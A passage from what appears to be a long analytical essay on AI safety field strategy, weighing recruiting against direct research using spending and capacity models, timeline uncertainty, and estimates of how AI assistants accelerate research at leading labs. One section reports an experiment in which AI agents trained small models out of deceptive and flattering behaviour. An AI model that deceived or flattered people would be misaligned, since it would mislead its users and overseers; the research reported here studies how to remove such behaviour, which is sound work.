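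Trammell also found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a "fire alarm", a final period when everyone knows AGI is close, depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results because they assumed no spending in that period. Cook had not yet worked through the other mistakes.

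Another commenter felt that funding so many more projects would clearly be a terrible idea and wondered which part of the model was wrong. One suggestion was that the model assumes an endless supply of slightly worse projects, while funders may already be supporting every good one. The model also ignores the damage that wild spending might do to the movement's reputation. The money was also less secure than it looked, because more than half of the $32 billion that Cook counted for effective altruism as a whole belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks.

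A commenter also asked whether crunching hardest after the most likely year for AGI was absurd enough to refute the capacity model. It is less absurd than it sounds, because with these inputs the log-normal curve peaks long before its median. A median of 2030 puts the most likely single year at about 2024, and a median of 2040 puts it at about 2028. Crunching after the peak can therefore still mean crunching well before the median.

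Cook later varied nearly all the inputs of the money model at once. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Both are above what the community was spending, but far below the 30% for the medium case with a 2030 median. The advice to spend more is therefore much more robust to uncertainty about the inputs than any particular rate is.

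### What a mistaken timeline costs

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used both models to estimate what better forecasts are worth. Cook compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, with a medium one, with a median of 2039. For each, Cook calculated the chance of success under the right plan and under the plan meant for the other timeline:

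| Model | True timeline | Wrong plan | Right plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Short | 11.3% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 14.8% | 21.7% | 45% |
| Money | Short | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |

(The summary at the top of Cook's post gives the two directions the wrong way round.)

In both models, wrongly planning for a short timeline is a worse mistake than wrongly planning for a medium one. A community that shifts to direct work too early gives up growth it would have had time to use. If it shifts too late and AGI comes early, it will still have done some direct work.

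Cook's results also imply how confident a community should be in a short timeline before it crunches early, though Cook does not work this out. If the community must choose one of the two plans, the wrong choice in the capacity model loses 2.1 percentage points if the timeline is short and 6.9 if it is medium, so it should crunch early only if it is at least 77% confident in the short timeline. In the money model, the threshold is 56%. A plan between the two would probably beat both, and the figures depend on Cook's guesses, but they suggest that a field split evenly between short and medium timelines should lean towards building.

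Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline hardly changes how well the best plan does, and changes of less than 10 percentage points make almost no difference anywhere. Forecasting work helps most when it corrects people who are very sure of short timelines, especially if safety is hard. Cook adds that crunching often builds capacity too, for example by giving people skills they will need later, so crunching by mistake does less harm than the models imply.

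### What one person should infer

An optimal schedule is a plan for dividing a whole field between activities, but nobody in AI safety assigns people across the whole field. A researcher can only choose her own work, given what others are doing. If the best plan has 14% of the field recruiting, she should do whichever activity is short of people, rather than recruit for 14% of her time or with 14% probability.

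In the example with diminishing returns to recruiting, whether a researcher should recruit depends on how much of the field is already recruiting, even if her timeline and abilities stay the same. With five years left and 5% of the field recruiting, one more year of field-building yields about 1.7 years of direct work, so she should recruit. If 30% is recruiting, it yields about 0.7 years, so she should stay in research.

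A field at its optimum would also get the same value from the last person or dollar in each activity. AI safety was once far from that point. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal recalls splitting the working week between technical grants and field-building grants in 2021, then moving to field-building full time because that team seemed several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks technical research opportunities have since improved a lot, but still calls field-building "massively underrated".

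A grantmaker who compared both kinds of grant first-hand is better placed to judge them than most people, but this one is not neutral, having then chosen field-building. The fellowships' strong focus on research supports the same conclusion, but it suggests a general shortage of organisers and managers, only some of whom would do field-building.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone whose timeline is shorter than her colleagues'. If she thinks AI will arrive before the field's recruiting pays off, direct work will seem to her even more neglected than her timeline alone implies. Cook makes this point about spending and crunching, which were both below the best rate at the time even on medium timelines. Work aimed at short timelines is also useful if AI takes longer because, as Forethought notes, it builds a research community that can take up other problems.

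Too many researchers may correct the same imbalance at once. Suppose 5% of a field of 1,000 is recruiting, the best share is 14%, and 300 researchers read the same essay and become recruiters. The field then has 350 recruiters instead of the ideal 140, and people may not notice for a year because the new recruits will still be in training. A researcher considering the switch should find out how many others are about to make it. She should also give more weight to what she is unusually good at, since she will keep that advantage even if the shortage ends.

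## What AI research assistants do to the value of extra people

In the models so far, a researcher gets as much done in 2030 as in 2026, and nothing useful once transformative AI arrives. But AI systems already do part of the research, and they could raise or lower the value of an extra person long before then. If AI replaces junior researchers, a recruit stops being useful some time before transformative AI arrives. If AI multiplies the amount of research each person can direct, a year of a recruit's work in 2029 is worth more than a year of anyone's work now. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this reference's own and use the base case.

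### When a newcomer stops adding anything

A junior researcher is useful as long as her work is worth more than the mentoring and computing power it takes. She stops being useful once AI does her tasks so well that a mentor gets more from an hour directing AI agents than from an hour directing her. This can happen even if AI doesn't outperform every human.

Suppose that happens H years from now. The recruiter's own year of direct work is unaffected because she would do it now, but her recruits' useful work ends at H instead of T. Recruiting is therefore worthwhile only if H is at least 3.2 years, or 4.2 with crowding, however far away transformative AI is. On a ten-year timeline, a year of recruiting yields 3.0 years of work if the recruits stay useful throughout. If they stop being useful after three years, it yields 0.9 years, less than the year of research the recruiter gave up.

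A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who started in AI safety over the following year would "forever lag behind" the best AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to be better than top experts in 2028 and would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. If the guess is right and a recruiter can't tell which newcomers will lag behind, her multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.25. T* then rises to 6.1 years, and with crowding she never breaks even.

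Someone replied that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research. They said most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake, and some from building tools that could, for example, help countries coordinate. They also said that bright newcomers will use AI to fill gaps in their skills, so newcomers don't need five years of research experience before they can contribute.

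The first commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who can't help with research would still struggle to advance because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. Managing AI agents may not give these newcomers a role either, since another agent could soon do that job as well as someone who knows little about AI safety.

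The effect on mentors is the most worrying for compounding. MATS relies on volunteer mentors, some of whom presumably take fellows partly to get help with their own research. If agents provide that help more easily, fewer people may offer to mentor, leaving the field with fewer ways to turn juniors into seniors. Faster learning is a benefit, but a smaller one. Halving the training delay takes six months off T*, while halving the multiplier adds almost three years.

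### When AI multiplies what a person can do

Now suppose people stay in charge and AI makes each of them more productive, so the value of what a person produces grows at a yearly rate q. This growth offsets crowding, and δ − q replaces δ in the earlier break-even formula. With a crowding discount of 0.125 and q at 0.2, T* falls from about 4.2 years to 2.9. If the arrival date is uncertain, with a constant hazard, the break-even median falls from 4.5 years to about two.

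| Growth in output per person (q) | Output per person after three years | T* with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 4.2 years |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times today's | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 times | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 times | 1.9 |

Even in the last row, where output per person doubles every year, a recruiter needs almost two years to break even, because her recruits spend the first year in training.

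AI assistance changes T* only if its effect on output grows over time. If AI doubled everyone's output tonight and then stopped improving, direct work now and a recruit's work in 2029 would both be worth twice as much, and T* would not change. So an estimate of how much AI helps today isn't enough to decide whether to recruit.

A survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a rough idea of the growth rate. It asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI tools made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027. This implies a q of about 0.43 for the year to March 2026 and 0.22 for the year after, which would put T* at 2.3 and 2.8 years.

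People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster, according to METR's February 2026 update. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the growth rate calculated from their answers is still right even though the levels are wrong, but nobody has checked whether they do. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but it could not measure how much more, partly because of which developers and tasks ended up in the newer experiment.

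There is also a difference between getting through more work and producing more of value. Suppose the field's output is the total amount of research labour raised to the power η, and AI makes the labour each person directs grow at a rate p. The value of an extra person then changes at the rate

ηp − (1 − η)g

where g is the growth in the number of researchers, as before. So q is ηp, not p. If η is 0.5 and each person directs 0.2 more labour a year, q is only 0.1 and T* is 3.4 years. Some of the extra experiments will duplicate what other people's agents are already running.

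### Adding to AI's work or directing it

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes two models that people often leave implicit when they say that most safety work will happen at "crunch time", the last stretch before very powerful AI. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a certain amount of research, and humans and AI each supply part of it. Because AI will supply most of it later, research done by people today adds little, so it makes more sense to work out how to get safe and useful research from future systems, or to campaign for a pause that gives those systems time to do it.

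In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge research that AI carries out, much as a professor supervises graduate students. How well they do this limits progress, so expertise built today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time. People should therefore deepen their understanding now and start on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether recruitment pays off. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour every year, and η is 0.5. If AI labour adds to human labour, AI systems crowd the field just as newcomers would. The crowding discount rises to about 0.35, and a recruiter with the base-case multiplier never breaks even. If the doubling instead comes from each person being able to direct more AI labour, the break-even time T* is about 2.5 years.

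But expertise raises output in the multiplicative model, and recruiting is only one way to add expertise. A researcher who spends the year on experiments also becomes a better supervisor of AI. If that year makes her 10% more productive for the rest of her career, and a year of recruiting would not have done so, the base-case T* rises from 3.2 to 4.1 years. One commenter finds language models useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because otherwise they can't spot convincing wrong answers. If that is typical, AI helps the recruiter more than it helps her recruits.

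Another commenter doubted that supervision would be the bottleneck for long. They argued that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem will gain more from improving scalable oversight (methods for checking AI systems whose work people can't easily judge) than from becoming an expert on the problem. Better oversight would let companies use stronger models at the same risk, which would help with other people's problems too. Someone objected that no one can measure that risk well enough to hold it constant. The commenter also favoured working now on whatever AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions, which are sensible subjects for recruits too.

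### What is happening at the leading companies

The most thorough outside look at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

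*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the main uncertainties in METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments.

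If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, since progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of four to nine, and perhaps ten by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. In July, Kwa (2026) derived a lower figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, eight times as much code makes her √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for smaller gains on the code that matters most. The methods differ too much to treat the gap between the July and November estimates as growth.

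Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, rather than to having ten researchers in place of one. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved that by hiring any number of people. This weakens arguments for recruitment that rest on headcount, but strengthens the case for recruiting people who could become one of the researchers who are sped up this way.

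Google DeepMind may be seeing something similar. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. A remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than METR's assessment.

In both cases, AI so far seems to be multiplying the researchers' output rather than replacing them, but that may not last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Someone who starts a year of training today would finish about six months after that.

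AI assistants that raise q also speed up AI research, which shortens T, the time until transformative AI. Suppose transformative AI is five years away at the old pace. Recruiting would be worthwhile, since T* with crowding is 4.2 years. If AI now doubles the pace of progress and gives safety researchers a q of 0.2, T* falls to 2.9 years, but transformative AI arrives in 2.5, too soon for recruiting to be worthwhile.

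The outlook is worse if AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. Many recruits will also have less access to AI because they will work outside the AI companies. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, reckons that these companies can run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can.

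### Measurements on safety research

The one good experiment on safety research itself supports the view that AI replaces researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time read the literature, proposed and tested methods, and shared the results. Their best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on larger models.

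Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day.

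Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. They did no better in 30 further runs of this kind than in 30 runs where they chose their own idea. This fits poorly with the multiplicative model, in which a good supervisor should make the agents more productive.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was not quite fair. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The contest also used problems that existing benchmarks measure well. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, leave the search for methods to AI and then refine what it finds. But a fellow's first project is often to find a method that improves a known benchmark, and the researchers who lost to the agents were at about the stage a successful recruit reaches in 2029.

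Work has sped up less where feedback is less clear. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that better tools alone could make their project three to five times faster, because much of the time went on running batches of small experiments and reading the results. Two months later, the team had moved from toy models to real ones, where experiments took longer and the results were harder to interpret, and the researcher had lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. This is one person's guess about one project, but it fits Anthropic's statement in April, which Kwa quotes, that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment.

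There seems to be no comparable measurement for policy and communications. AI can draft a briefing quickly, but a legislator still has to find time to read it and decide whether to trust the person who sent it. Laboratory science has a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found AI was helping researchers less in the lab than elsewhere. Until someone measures policy work, it is safest to assume that q is near zero and the useful horizon is close to T, which leaves the threshold at about 4.2 years with crowding.

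The evidence therefore suggests that AI will replace people in research that a benchmark can score, and soon enough that recruiters should hesitate to train anyone who would need a full year to learn it. It suggests more weakly that AI will multiply the output of people who choose the problems, build the tests and judge whether a result means anything. Newcomers usually learn these skills by doing the kind of research AI is taking over, so a programme may need to teach judgement directly, perhaps by having fellows critique the work of AI agents from the first week. Nobody has yet shown how long it takes to teach judgement directly.
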